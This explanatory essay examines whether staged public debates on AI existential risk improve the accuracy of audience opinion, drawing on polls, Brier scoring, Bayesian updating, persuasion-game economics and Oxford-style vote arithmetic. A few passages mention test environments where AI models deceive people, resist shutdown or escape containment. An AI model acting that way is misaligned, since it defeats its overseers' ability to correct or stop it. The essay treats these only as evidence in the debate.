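# Does structured public debate make opinion on AI risk more accurate?

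## What would it mean for a debate to make opinion on AI risk more accurate?

AI existential risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree widely about the size of that chance, and some have argued about it on stage. In a structured public debate, the organisers set a motion, give opposing speakers timed turns and invite an audience. A typical motion, from the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, is "AI research and development poses an existential threat". At an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more support wins.

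A win of that kind shows that people changed their minds. Whether they changed them for the better is harder to establish, because nobody knows the true level of the risk. Five kinds of evidence bear on the question:

- Audience votes count how many people at a debate changed sides.
- In persuasion experiments, researchers show people arguments and compare their beliefs with those of a control group.
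- In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts.
- In disputes among forecasters, people with opposing estimates put numbers on their beliefs, argue at length and look for the questions that divide them.
- In AI debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides, often on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

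### Where public opinion stands

Most Americans would now come to such a debate already worried. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38% of US adults said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Two listeners who agree that AI "poses an existential threat" may therefore have quite different threats in mind.

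Other autumn polls had similar results. In October, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

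Concern is a feeling, though, and people who share it can assign the risk very different probabilities. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys based on random samples. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the percentages depended on the wording, and 37% of people chose a middle answer when Pew offered one. Roser reasonably reads Quinnipiac's 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk to human survival, but someone who believes this could put the probability at 1% or at 90%.

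Answers to polls that ask about likelihood vary widely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that Public First ran online in mid-September. Of those polled, 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. Wording explains part of the gap between Jain's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73%. The sample and the date may explain some of the rest, since Jain's poll closed on June 3 and Quinnipiac's came after a round of warnings about rogue AI agents.

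Concern about AI has risen unevenly. Pew Research Center found that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and between 50% and 52% every year since. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

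### Persuasion, agreement, confidence, knowledge and accuracy

A debate could change these opinions in several ways that are easy to confuse. Persuasion moves a listener closer to a speaker's position. Agreement increases when listeners' beliefs move closer together. Confidence is how sure a listener is of her answer, and knowledge is the relevant true facts she can call on. Accuracy is how close her belief is to the probability that the best available evidence supports. Nobody can state that probability for AI existential risk, but the definition is clear enough to show that persuasion, agreement, confidence and knowledge can all increase while accuracy falls.

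The amount of agreement between groups doesn't show how accurate their opinions are. Liberals and conservatives were three points apart in 2023 and are 17 points apart now, but neither gap shows which group was closer to the truth. Someone who learns ten true facts, all picked by one side, knows more than before but may hold a less accurate view. A listener who arrives undecided and leaves certain has also become less accurate if the evidence supports a middling figure.

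### Scoring a belief

Calibration is one of two standard ways to judge probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. It is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 10%, the event happens about one time in ten. Calibration alone is a low bar, because it doesn't require a forecaster to distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. If 10 of 100 possible events happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gave 100% to the ten that happened and 0% to the rest.

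The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, distinguishes these two forecasters. It is the average, across questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09, and the one who picked out the right ten scores 0.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the right probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%. A listener who puts it at p has an expected score of

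0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²

which simplifies to 0.09 + (p − 0.1)². The 0.09 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome itself, and no listener can get below it. The squared term is the cost of having the wrong probability.

| Listener's belief | Score if the catastrophe happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
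| 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.0925 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Suppose the correct probability is 10%. A listener who starts at 5% is too low, so a speaker who argues for a higher figure pushes her in the right direction. If she moves to 10%, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, improves from 0.0925 to 0.09. If she moves to 15%, it is 0.0925 again. If she moves to 40%, it nearly doubles to 0.18, even though the speaker was right that she had underestimated the risk.

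The score is a poor measure of how much an error matters. A listener who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0% has an expected score of 0.10, barely worse than the ideal, but a government that believed 0% would act very differently from one that believed 10%. A different rule, the logarithmic score, infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens.

A debate can also make each listener more accurate while making the audience's average belief less accurate. Suppose the true probability is 10%, and half the audience believes it is 0% while the other half believes it is 20%. The average belief is exactly right, but each listener has an expected Brier score of 0.10, where lower is better. If a debate moves everyone to 15%, each listener's expected score improves to 0.0925, while the expected score of the average belief worsens from 0.09 to 0.0925.

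A yes/no vote doesn't measure any of this. A person who puts the risk at 2% may well vote that AI "poses an existential threat", since a one-in-fifty chance of extinction is a threat by any ordinary standard. A person at 60% will vote yes too. If the right figure is 10%, the two voters' expected scores are 0.0964 and 0.34. A debate that moved every yes voter from 5% to 40% would not change the vote, but it would make their beliefs much less accurate. The vote can also change when accuracy does not. If a large block of listeners would vote yes only above 10%, and the debate nudged them from 9% to 11%, the swing (the change in a side's share of the vote, in percentage points) would be huge, but their accuracy would be the same as before.

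### What a listener can expect of her own beliefs

If nobody can score the belief, it may still be possible to judge how it changes. A Bayesian is someone who revises her probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence arrives. Let H be the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe, and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

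The left side is her belief before she hears the evidence, and the right side is the average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The two must be equal, so if she expects a debate to leave her more worried on average, she should already be more worried.

A Bayesian can follow the rule and still predict the direction of her next change of mind, though people often think otherwise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, explained this in a 2023 essay with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is one, he gives it a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will pass a sign a mile on that marks the river as safe. There is an 80% chance that he sees no sign and his estimate rises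 to 10%, and a 20% chance that he sees the sign and his estimate falls to zero. He can therefore predict that his estimate will probably rise, even though the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 8%.

So the direction of a change in opinion can be predictable, but there is a limit to how likely a listener should think a large rise is. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that her probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. By the same arithmetic, a listener who puts the risk at 5% before a debate should think there is at most a one-in-eight chance that she will put it at 40% afterwards.

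*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) builds a test on this rule. The test works without knowing the right answer, which makes it attractive for a subject like extinction. Augenblick and Rabin measure a person's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives, so her uncertainty at 10% is 0.09. They measure her movement as the sum of the squared changes in that probability. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. They applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities over time for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified.

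When the listener jumps from 5% to 40%, her movement is about 0.12, but her uncertainty rises from 0.0475 to 0.24. One jump like that proves little, because surprising evidence does sometimes arrive. A habit of such jumps would suggest overreaction. Passing the test is weak evidence of anything good, since a listener who ignores every argument and never moves also passes. The test also requires numerical beliefs recorded at several points in time, which a show of hands doesn't provide.

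All of this concerns what the listener herself can foresee. An organiser who has read both speakers' notes may know that one of them is about to reveal a striking finding, and can safely predict which way the audience will move even if everyone in it reasons well. An outsider's successful prediction of a shift therefore doesn't prove that the audience is irrational. Nor does it prove that opinion has become more accurate, because the organiser could have made the same prediction from knowing that one speaker is funnier. Someone who already knew the truth could expect good reasoners to move towards it on average, but inferring the truth from that movement also requires assuming that the listeners are good reasoners, which is usually the point in dispute.

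A shift in opinion is more suspect if the listeners could have predicted it themselves. Suppose ten debates on one motion all moved their audiences towards the sceptics, and later audiences knew this. They should have taken it into account before the first speech. If they still shifted by the usual amount, something other than new evidence would be moving them. The essay *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* makes a similar argument about politics, where ideological sorting means that people's beliefs often change predictably. Carlsmith adds an exception for cases where the later shift is itself an error. A nervous flyer who knows she will overrate the danger once she is on the plane has no reason to adopt that fear in advance.

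### Stand-ins for the truth

Extinction can happen at most once, and no one would be left to score the forecasts. Survival would also be little evidence of which forecasts were accurate. If the right probability was 10% and no catastrophe came, a listener who had said 5% would still score better than one who had said 10%. Researchers therefore need a measurable proxy for accuracy, and each candidate has a serious weakness.

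Researchers can ask about events that will resolve within a year or two, such as whether an AI system will reach a given benchmark score or whether a company will report that an agent escaped its test environment. Large errors show up fairly quickly. If the right answer to each question is 10%, about 16 independent questions are enough for the gap in scores between a forecaster who says 40% and one who says 10% to reach two standard errors. Distinguishing 5% from 10% by the same standard takes nearly 600. A more serious problem is that accuracy about the near term may not carry over to the long term. In the waterfall example, the man could be excellent at predicting the sign and have no idea how big the drop is. If AI risk is like that, with few early clues about how bad things will get, then a good record on benchmark questions is weak evidence of good judgement about extinction.

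Factual knowledge is easier to test, and people benefit somewhat from a debate that leaves them better informed. But the results of a test can depend on which facts it covers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, scored Americans on what they knew about the technology. High scorers were more likely to see its risks as good reasons not to develop it. The quiz covered AI's ability to deceive humans and to take actions that prevent its own shutdown, and people who know about those abilities have already heard part of the case for worry. People who scored high on a quiz about failed predictions of AI progress might have been less worried. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't establish that learning the facts caused the concern.

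Checking whether a person's answers are consistent requires no outside facts. Carlsmith once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced AI by that date at 65%. Together, these figures implied that if such AI arrived, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he did not expect to feel nearly that safe, and concluded that 5% was too low. A debate that prompted listeners to make such checks would be useful. Jain's poll may show another inconsistency, since a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues, although a voter who thinks politicians can do nothing about the risk could defend that combination. Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, however, and Carlsmith could also have removed his inconsistency by deciding to feel safer.

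Another approach is to check whether people's opinions move in the same direction as those of people who become better informed. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used this standard in *DeliberationBench* to judge the influence of chatbots. In their study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, most about policy proposals and a control group about travel. They then compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. The two sets of changes tended to go in the same direction after the policy conversations, but not in the control group. However, the deliberative polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues warn that chatbots and deliberative polls could produce similar changes through different processes.

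A more basic problem for AI risk is that well-informed people don't share a position that others could move towards. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. Carlsmith's own estimate, which he later discarded, was 5%, or 250,000 times larger. Even where informed people agree, they may all have overlooked the same thing.

The last proxy for accuracy is whether true claims persuade more than false ones. An experimenter could write pairs of speeches in the same style, one based on accurate claims and the other on invented ones, and measure which changes listeners' opinions more. If the accurate speeches consistently had the larger effect, that would mean argument moves opinion somewhat towards the truth. But this method only works for claims that someone can check, and disagreements about AI risk are mostly over forecasts or how much weight a fact deserves.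 If both speakers made only true statements, the experiment couldn't show which of them should persuade more.

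## Why might argument between opponents favour the truth, and when should it fail?

Speakers who make only true statements can still mislead an audience by leaving things out. Economists have studied whether the presence of an opponent prevents this. In a persuasion game, speakers want a listener to reach a particular conclusion. She can check the facts they present, so they can hide facts but not invent them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between such speakers brings out everything the listener needs. They found that this depends on how sceptical and well informed she is, and on how far the speakers' interests conflict.

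### The persuasion game, step by step

Suppose a company has run four safety tests on an AI system, and a listener wants to know how likely it is that the system is dangerous. Each test ends in a warning or a pass. A dangerous system produces a warning three times in four and a safe one produces a warning one time in four, so each warning triples the odds of danger and each pass divides them by three. The listener starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The tests gave three warnings and one pass, so the odds should become

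(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × (1/3) = 1

which is a probability of 50%.

The first speaker knows all four results and wants the listener to worry as much as possible, so she shows the three warnings and leaves out the pass. A credulous listener counts only the results she shows and ends at 75%. A sceptical listener notices that one test is missing and infers that it was a pass, because the speaker would have shown another warning. This listener reaches the right estimate of 50%.

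A speaker who wants to raise the listener's estimate of the risk, and who has all four warnings, will show all four because showing fewer would raise it less. The listener can therefore assume that anyone who shows fewer has fewer. A speaker with three warnings will then show all three, since if she showed two the listener would assume she had only two. The same reasoning applies at each lower number, so the listener can infer that a speaker who shows no warnings has none. Economists call this process unravelling. It means that a listener who knows which facts exist and what the speaker wants doesn't need a second speaker.

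The credulous listener does need a second speaker. He wants her to worry as little as possible, so he shows her the pass. When both speak, she sees all four results and reaches 50% without thinking about anyone's motives.

| Who speaks | Results shown | Credulous listener | Sceptical listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed speaker alone | Three warnings | 75% | 50% |
| Reassuring speaker alone | One pass | 3.6% | 50% |
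| Both | All four | 50% | 50% |

The best theoretical argument for public debate comes from Milgrom and Roberts, who found that if the speakers' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the listener's need for prior knowledge and sophistication. Every fact then helps one of the speakers, who has a reason to reveal it. If both speakers would rather withhold a fact, the listener needs to be sceptical again.

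### Listeners who are not sceptical enough

Laboratory listeners tend to fall between the two types in the table. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes the usual finding that, when only one attribute matters, senders often withhold bad information and receivers remain too optimistic about what they haven't seen. In the paper's own experiment, senders disclosed more bad information when they could reveal two attributes instead of one.

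Competition also increases disclosure. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that sellers often reported selectively, and that buyers bid with some suspicion but not enough to correct for it. Sellers revealed more when they had rivals. Experiments disagree about whether the extra disclosure leaves buyers better off, so an opponent probably makes up for some of an audience's lack of scepticism, but not all of it.

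### Claims that nobody can check

If the two speakers could invent test results, one would report four warnings and the other would report four passes, whatever the real results were. The listener would learn nothing and stay at 10%. Some theoretical models predict that listeners can do better than this even when they can't verify claims. But when Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari tested a version in which two opposed senders could misreport to one receiver, competition did not improve decisions.

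Many claims in a public debate fall between the two extremes. A listener could look up a statistic at home but not from her seat. If the opposing speaker says it is wrong, the listener has two conflicting claims about the statistic as well as two about the motion.

### Unequal information and unequal skill

If the alarmed speaker argues alone, and there is an even chance that she never saw the fourth result, her silence about it becomes ambiguous. A sceptical listener who calculates correctly ends at 68%, which is the right estimate given what they have heard but 18 points higher than the four results justify. An opponent can't correct this without having seen the missing result.

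Unequal skill can do the same damage, because listeners miss a fact that a clumsy speaker fails to get across, just as they would if it were hidden. Scepticism can make this worse, because a listener who assumes that both speakers are competent will take the clumsy one's silence as a sign that he has nothing to show.

A judge can benefit from one side being better informed, provided the judge knows which side it is. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates the case himself. The adversarial procedure did better even when the investigating arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties, because an arbitrator who hears both sides can decide which of them has to prove its case.

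In a simple example, one fact will settle a dispute between a company and its critic, and it is equally likely to favour either. An investigator finds the fact 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, so he is right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the two parties search and a judge decides. The company finds the fact 90% of the time and the critic 30%, which also averages 60%, and each reveals it only if it helps their own case. If neither reveals anything, the judge rules against the company, because it would probably have found a fact in its favour. The judge is wrong only when the fact favours the company and the company has missed it, so he is right 95% of the time. The gain depends on one side being more likely to find the fact and on the judge knowing which side that is.

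Other economists are less convinced. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) modelled an adversarial judge who bases an estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, and an ideal investigator who averages a neutral sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator has no bias, and neither procedure was better in every case. An obvious weakness of the judge's method is that a side that can afford to search for longer will usually find more extreme evidence.

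### Too little time

Time limits may be the most serious problem for a staged debate. Suppose the company ran 20 tests and each speaker has time to present three. If there were at least three warnings and three passes, the audience will hear three of each. The right estimate is 90% if the tests produced 12 warnings and 8 passes, but about 0.1% if they produced 8 warnings and 12 passes. The audience would hear the same debate in both cases, and even a perfectly sceptical listener would leave with the 10% estimate she started with.

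Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*) ran an experiment in which an informed sender chose what to show from a larger pool of verifiable evidence. This selection often distorted communication more than concealment did. A speaker who has 50 true facts and eight minutes to speak has wide freedom to choose which facts to present.

Time limits also mean that a speaker who presents one fact gives up the chance to present another. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) showed that when speakers must give something up to disclose information, each may reveal less if she expects the others to reveal more. Adding speakers can then leave the listener worse off.

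### Do people recognise a good argument?

The listener in these examples knows that a warning triples the odds. Speakers in a real debate spend much of their time arguing about how much a piece of evidence should change the odds, so the audience also has to judge their reasoning.

Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* gives some grounds for optimism. Their argumentative theory holds that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could use arguments to persuade others and to decide when to accept what others tell them. Someone trying to persuade has little use for evidence against her own view, which would explain why people are so prone to confirmation bias. But a listener loses out if she accepts bad arguments or rejects good ones. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* describes people as biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but objective and demanding when they evaluate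 other people's.

If he is right, a debate divides the work sensibly, with biased speakers searching for arguments and a more objective audience judging them. The evolutionary story is hard to test, but the case for debate depends only on the behavioural claim that listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones.

Group experiments support the claim that argument favours the truth for one kind of problem. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a logical rule. About 10% get it right alone, and Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which people working in groups reached 80%. But groups might do well simply because members follow whoever sounds most certain, and that person is often right.

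Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the two explanations. They gave 42 people at a university in Paris three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each participant then read a printed argument taken from an earlier participant's explanation, with no sign of how confident that person had been. People with the wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. People with the right answer who read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35 cases.

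A second puzzle allowed a stricter test. Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly think there is no way to tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 changed their minds after reading a single argument, and the most confident switched about as often as the rest. None of the 19 people with the right answer switched. When the researchers changed the wording of the question slightly so that the same argument no longer worked, it persuaded only one person in 26, so people were responding to the argument's logic.

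The effect was stronger face to face. Among Swiss students, 22% solved the Linda puzzle alone and 63% got it right after discussing it in small groups. In all 11 groups where at least one member had started with the right answer, the group adopted it, and in five of those a single student had faced a unanimous majority. Even a logic puzzle can leave room for dispute, though. Trouche and colleagues had to leave out one group that argued that a widower may count as neither married nor unmarried, and so rejected the standard answer.

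### When the right answer loses

The more confident person sometimes prevails even when wrong. In an earlier experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, which Trouche and colleagues describe, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, the pair adopted the wrong answer in 7 of 12 cases.

The right answer may fail to win an argument when the people who have it can't explain why a tempting alternative is wrong. In one puzzle for ten-year-olds, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He has made €20, but €10 is a tempting answer because buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for feels like a loss. Among groups with a correct member, 8 of 13 adopted the right answer on this puzzle, compared with 14 of 15 on two other puzzles. The children who were right could add up the sums, but they may not have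 been able to explain the mistake behind the €10 answer.

The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out the conditions for a correct answer to spread. The problem must have an answer that people can demonstrate within a shared system of words or mathematics. Listeners must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Problems on which experts disagree are unlikely to meet these conditions. Stanovich and West found that on some probability problems, arguments for the textbook answer persuaded no better than arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues find this unsurprising, because specialists had argued over those problems for years.

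Argument can still help when nobody can prove which answer is right. Mercier collects studies in which discussion improved economic and political forecasts, medical diagnoses and judicial decisions, though the gains were much smaller than on logic puzzles.

These results come from discussions, but most people at a public debate only listen. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A debate audience is in between, because it hears reasons but can't discuss them. Mercier points out that people who hear an argument and can't reply often think of objections that nobody answers, and may come away surer of their original view. For example, written messages in favour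 of flu vaccination had little effect, while conversations with experts raised support for vaccination. A good opponent on stage will raise some of the audience's objections and force a reply, but she can't know every listener's objections.

The incentives also differ. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion seems to help when members of a group disagree but have common incentives. The students all wanted to solve the puzzle, whereas each speaker in an Oxford-style debate wants to win the vote. A speaker who realises halfway through that her opponent is right still has an incentive to keep arguing her side.

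### Which of these conditions hold for AI risk?

The central claims about AI existential risk fit the persuasion game badly. Nobody has built a system far more capable than people, so no speaker knows whether one would try to take control. Competition between speakers therefore can't bring out a hidden answer, and a judge gains little by treating a speaker's silence as evidence against their side. The arguments are mostly public already, and informed people still disagree enormously about how much weight they deserve. An audience with no training in the subject is unlikely to settle that in 90 minutes.

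Speakers on opposite sides of the motion may also share some interests. A critic who calls AI an existential threat and an executive who says it will transform the economy both benefit if the audience believes the technology is extremely powerful, so both might leave out evidence that progress is slower than people think.

Both sides face points that take much longer to answer than to make. "Why not just switch it off?" takes a few seconds to ask. A proper answer has to explain why a system with almost any goal might have a reason to avoid shutdown, why training could produce a system that acts on that reason, and why its developers might not notice until it was too late. Each step is open to challenge, and a speaker who skips one looks evasive. Similarly, a speaker can describe an AI-designed pandemic in one sentence, while her sceptical opponent may need ten minutes on laboratory work,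 equipment and detection to explain why he thinks it unlikely. As with the stamp puzzle, being right may not be enough if the speaker can't show what is wrong with the tempting answer. Some researchers studying AI debate try to avoid this problem by having the judge check only the step on which the two sides disagree, but a live audience can rarely do that.

Part of the dispute over AI risk can now be tested, because it is about systems that exist. People once had only thought experiments to judge whether an AI would deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown. Researchers can now put a model in a test environment, record what it does and publish the transcript. The persuasion game fits a dispute about such a test fairly well. The evidence is checkable, one speaker or the other will want to show it, and the developer usually knows more than its critics, so an audience can reasonably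 hold the developer's silence against it. If a sceptic objects that the instructions pushed the model into misbehaving, researchers can change the instructions and run the test again. A debater who claims that no current system would ever do such a thing runs a real risk of being proved wrong.

Selection is still a danger, because researchers run many tests and a speaker will choose the most striking ones. Even if both sides present every result, the audience must still decide how much tests of today's systems show about much more capable ones. Suppose the same four test results are used to judge whether some future system will be dangerous. A listener who thinks each warning triples the odds and each pass divides them by three ends at 50%. One who thinks the tests are less informative, and uses a factor of 1.5, ends at 20%. One who thinks they have no bearing on future systems stays at 10%.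 All three accept the same facts, and transcripts of present systems cannot settle which factor is right.

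## What does a before-and-after audience vote measure?

A side can win an Oxford-style debate while most of the audience still disagrees with it, because the winner is the side that gains more support. Intelligence Squared US, a New York series that began in 2006 and is now called Open to Debate, uses this rule. People can vote for the motion, against it or undecided, and the side whose numbers change the most in percentage points wins, as the series' moderator explained in Slate's *John Donvan of Intelligence Squared U.S* (2015). If the For side goes from 45% to 50% and the Against side from 30% to 38%, Against wins by eight points to five.

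The Munk Debates also compare two votes, but they publish results for only two camps, so one side's gain is the other's loss. They ask a separate question at the start about whether people are open to changing their minds. In 2018 the organisers wrongly announced a large swing to Steve Bannon, who had argued against David Frum that the future of western politics is populist. Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate* (2018) corrected this the next day, explaining that the hall had been shown the answers to the question about open minds. The real final vote was 28% for Bannon and 72% for Frum. CTV News' *'Technical error' blamed for wrong results at controversial Toronto Munk debate* gives the same 28% for the opening vote, so the debate was a draw.

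iNFOnews reported that no one had changed their mind, but a swing of zero doesn't show that. At a debate on whether western democracy is threatening suicide, described in Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*, 8% of the audience went from For to Against and another 8% went from Against to For. One listener in six had changed sides, with no effect on the result. The undecided, who fell from 28% to 6%, settled it.

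Organisers and debaters often confuse these quantities. Open to Debate (2025) advertises that 32% of its audience changes its mind on average, which seems to count everyone who moved in any direction and so can't be compared with a swing. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* describes a debate on globalisation at which the Against vote rose from 45% to 61%, and concludes that 16% of the audience changed their minds, though 16% is only the minimum. Matt Taibbi, who argued in a 2022 debate that people shouldn't trust the mainstream media, wrote in *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada* that his side started with 48%. It finished with 67%, which he called a 39% swing. The swing was 19 points, which is roughly 39% of 48.

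### How far audiences move

In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, the political scientist Lee Drutman (2016) analysed 119 Intelligence Squared debates. He left out undecided voters and calculated each side's share of the decided voters before and after each debate. The winning side gained 10.3 percentage points on average. The median shift was 15.3 points in debates on science and technology and 7.6 in debates on politics. Drutman suggests that opinion shifts more on science because audiences know less about it, arrive with fewer strong opinions and get fewer cues from their political party.

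The average shift towards the winner is positive almost by definition, since the winner is the side that gained. But ten points is too large a shift to be chance, so something at these events moves many people in the same direction. If 300 people with decided views each had an independent 10% chance of switching sides, random variation would usually move the shares by less than two points.

Drutman also found that positions popular at the start tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it. The pattern was strongest on science and technology and much weaker on economics and politics. He concluded that initial consensus is often illusory. But part of the pattern could appear even if the consensus were real and both sides argued equally well.

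### Why popular positions lose ground

The switching rate is the share of one camp that moves to another camp during a debate. Suppose there are only two camps, and both have the same switching rate s. A side that starts with a share p keeps p(1 − s) of the audience and gains s(1 − p) from its opponents, so it ends with

p(1 − s) + s(1 − p) = p + s(1 − 2p)

If a fraction s of each camp switches sides, the share of a side that starts at p changes by s(1 − 2p), which is negative whenever p is above one half. The worried side started with 67% at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI. If a tenth of each camp had switched, it would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending at 63.6%. It would have lost the debate because its share fell, even though both sides persuaded the same fraction of their opponents.

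| Starting share | Share afterwards if 10% of each camp switches | How many times its opponents' conversion rate the side needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 1.2 |
| 67% | 63.6% | 2 |
| 80% | 74% | 4 |
| 90% | 82% | 9 |

If 10% of each side switches, each debate moves both sides' shares a fifth of the way toward 50%. After five debates, the side that started at 67% would be below 56%. In the extreme case, as Bryan Caplan, an economist who won a vote of this kind on immigration, pointed out in Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, someone who defends a position that nobody holds at the start cannot lose.

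The economist Robin Hanson noticed the pattern years before Drutman did. For *Why Refuse To Debate*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compiled the results of 27 debates and found that the side with less initial support almost always gained. He guessed that giving a position half of a long, prominent event makes it seem closer to equally plausible. A reader replied that a position that deserves 90% support should have arguments good enough to convert nine people for every one it loses. That is a fair challenge, but the remaining 10% may have already heard those arguments and rejected them. Many of the 90% may also hold their view for a reason that no speaker mentions, such as trust in the scientists who study the question.

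Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics*, found the pattern suspicious. If debaters are evenly matched on average, he argued, an audience that arrives 30% in favour should leave 30% in favour on average, because new information shouldn't swing people systematically one way. This resembles the rule that a Bayesian can't expect her probability to rise or fall on average. But that rule applies to each listener's probability, and a vote records only whether that probability is above or below some threshold.

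Suppose 70% of an audience thinks a motion has a 60% chance of being right, and the other 30% gives it a 10% chance. The debate is equally likely to raise or lower everyone's estimate, by 20 points for the first group and by 10 for the second, so nobody's expected belief changes. The second group votes Against either way, but the first group votes For if its estimate rises to 80% and Against if it falls to 40%. Support after the debate is therefore either 70% or 0%. The average is 35%, half the original level, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Tabarrok considered whether the larger camp might hold its view less firmly, but doubted it because opinion in the world doesn't seem to drift towards 50:50 on every question. Outside formal debates, however, the two sides rarely get equal time.

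### Converting more people and still losing

Since 2012, Intelligence Squared has recorded how many people moved between each pair of camps. Dylan O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* uses these records to compare the official results of 88 debates with a second measure. On that measure, a side wins only if it converts a larger share of its opponents and a larger share of the undecided than the other side does. If it does only one of these, the debate has no winner.

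The measures named opposite winners in six debates:

| Motion | For / Against / Undecided before | Change in For | Change in Against | Official winner | Winner on switching rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe spaces are dangerous (2018) | 57 / 25 / 18 | −1 | +10 | Against | For |
| Preserve net neutrality (2018) | 60 / 23 / 17 | 0 | +8 | Against | For |
| Legalize assisted suicide (2014) | 63 / 11 / 26 | +4 | +11 | Against | For |
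| Break up the big banks (2013) | 35 / 19 / 46 | +13 | +20 | Against | For |
| Pentagon budget cuts help America's enemies (2013) | 20 / 58 / 22 | +9 | +8 | For | Against |
| The Republican Party must seize the center or die (2013) | 63 / 14 / 23 | +2 | +14 | Against | For |

In all six, the official winner was the side that started with less support.

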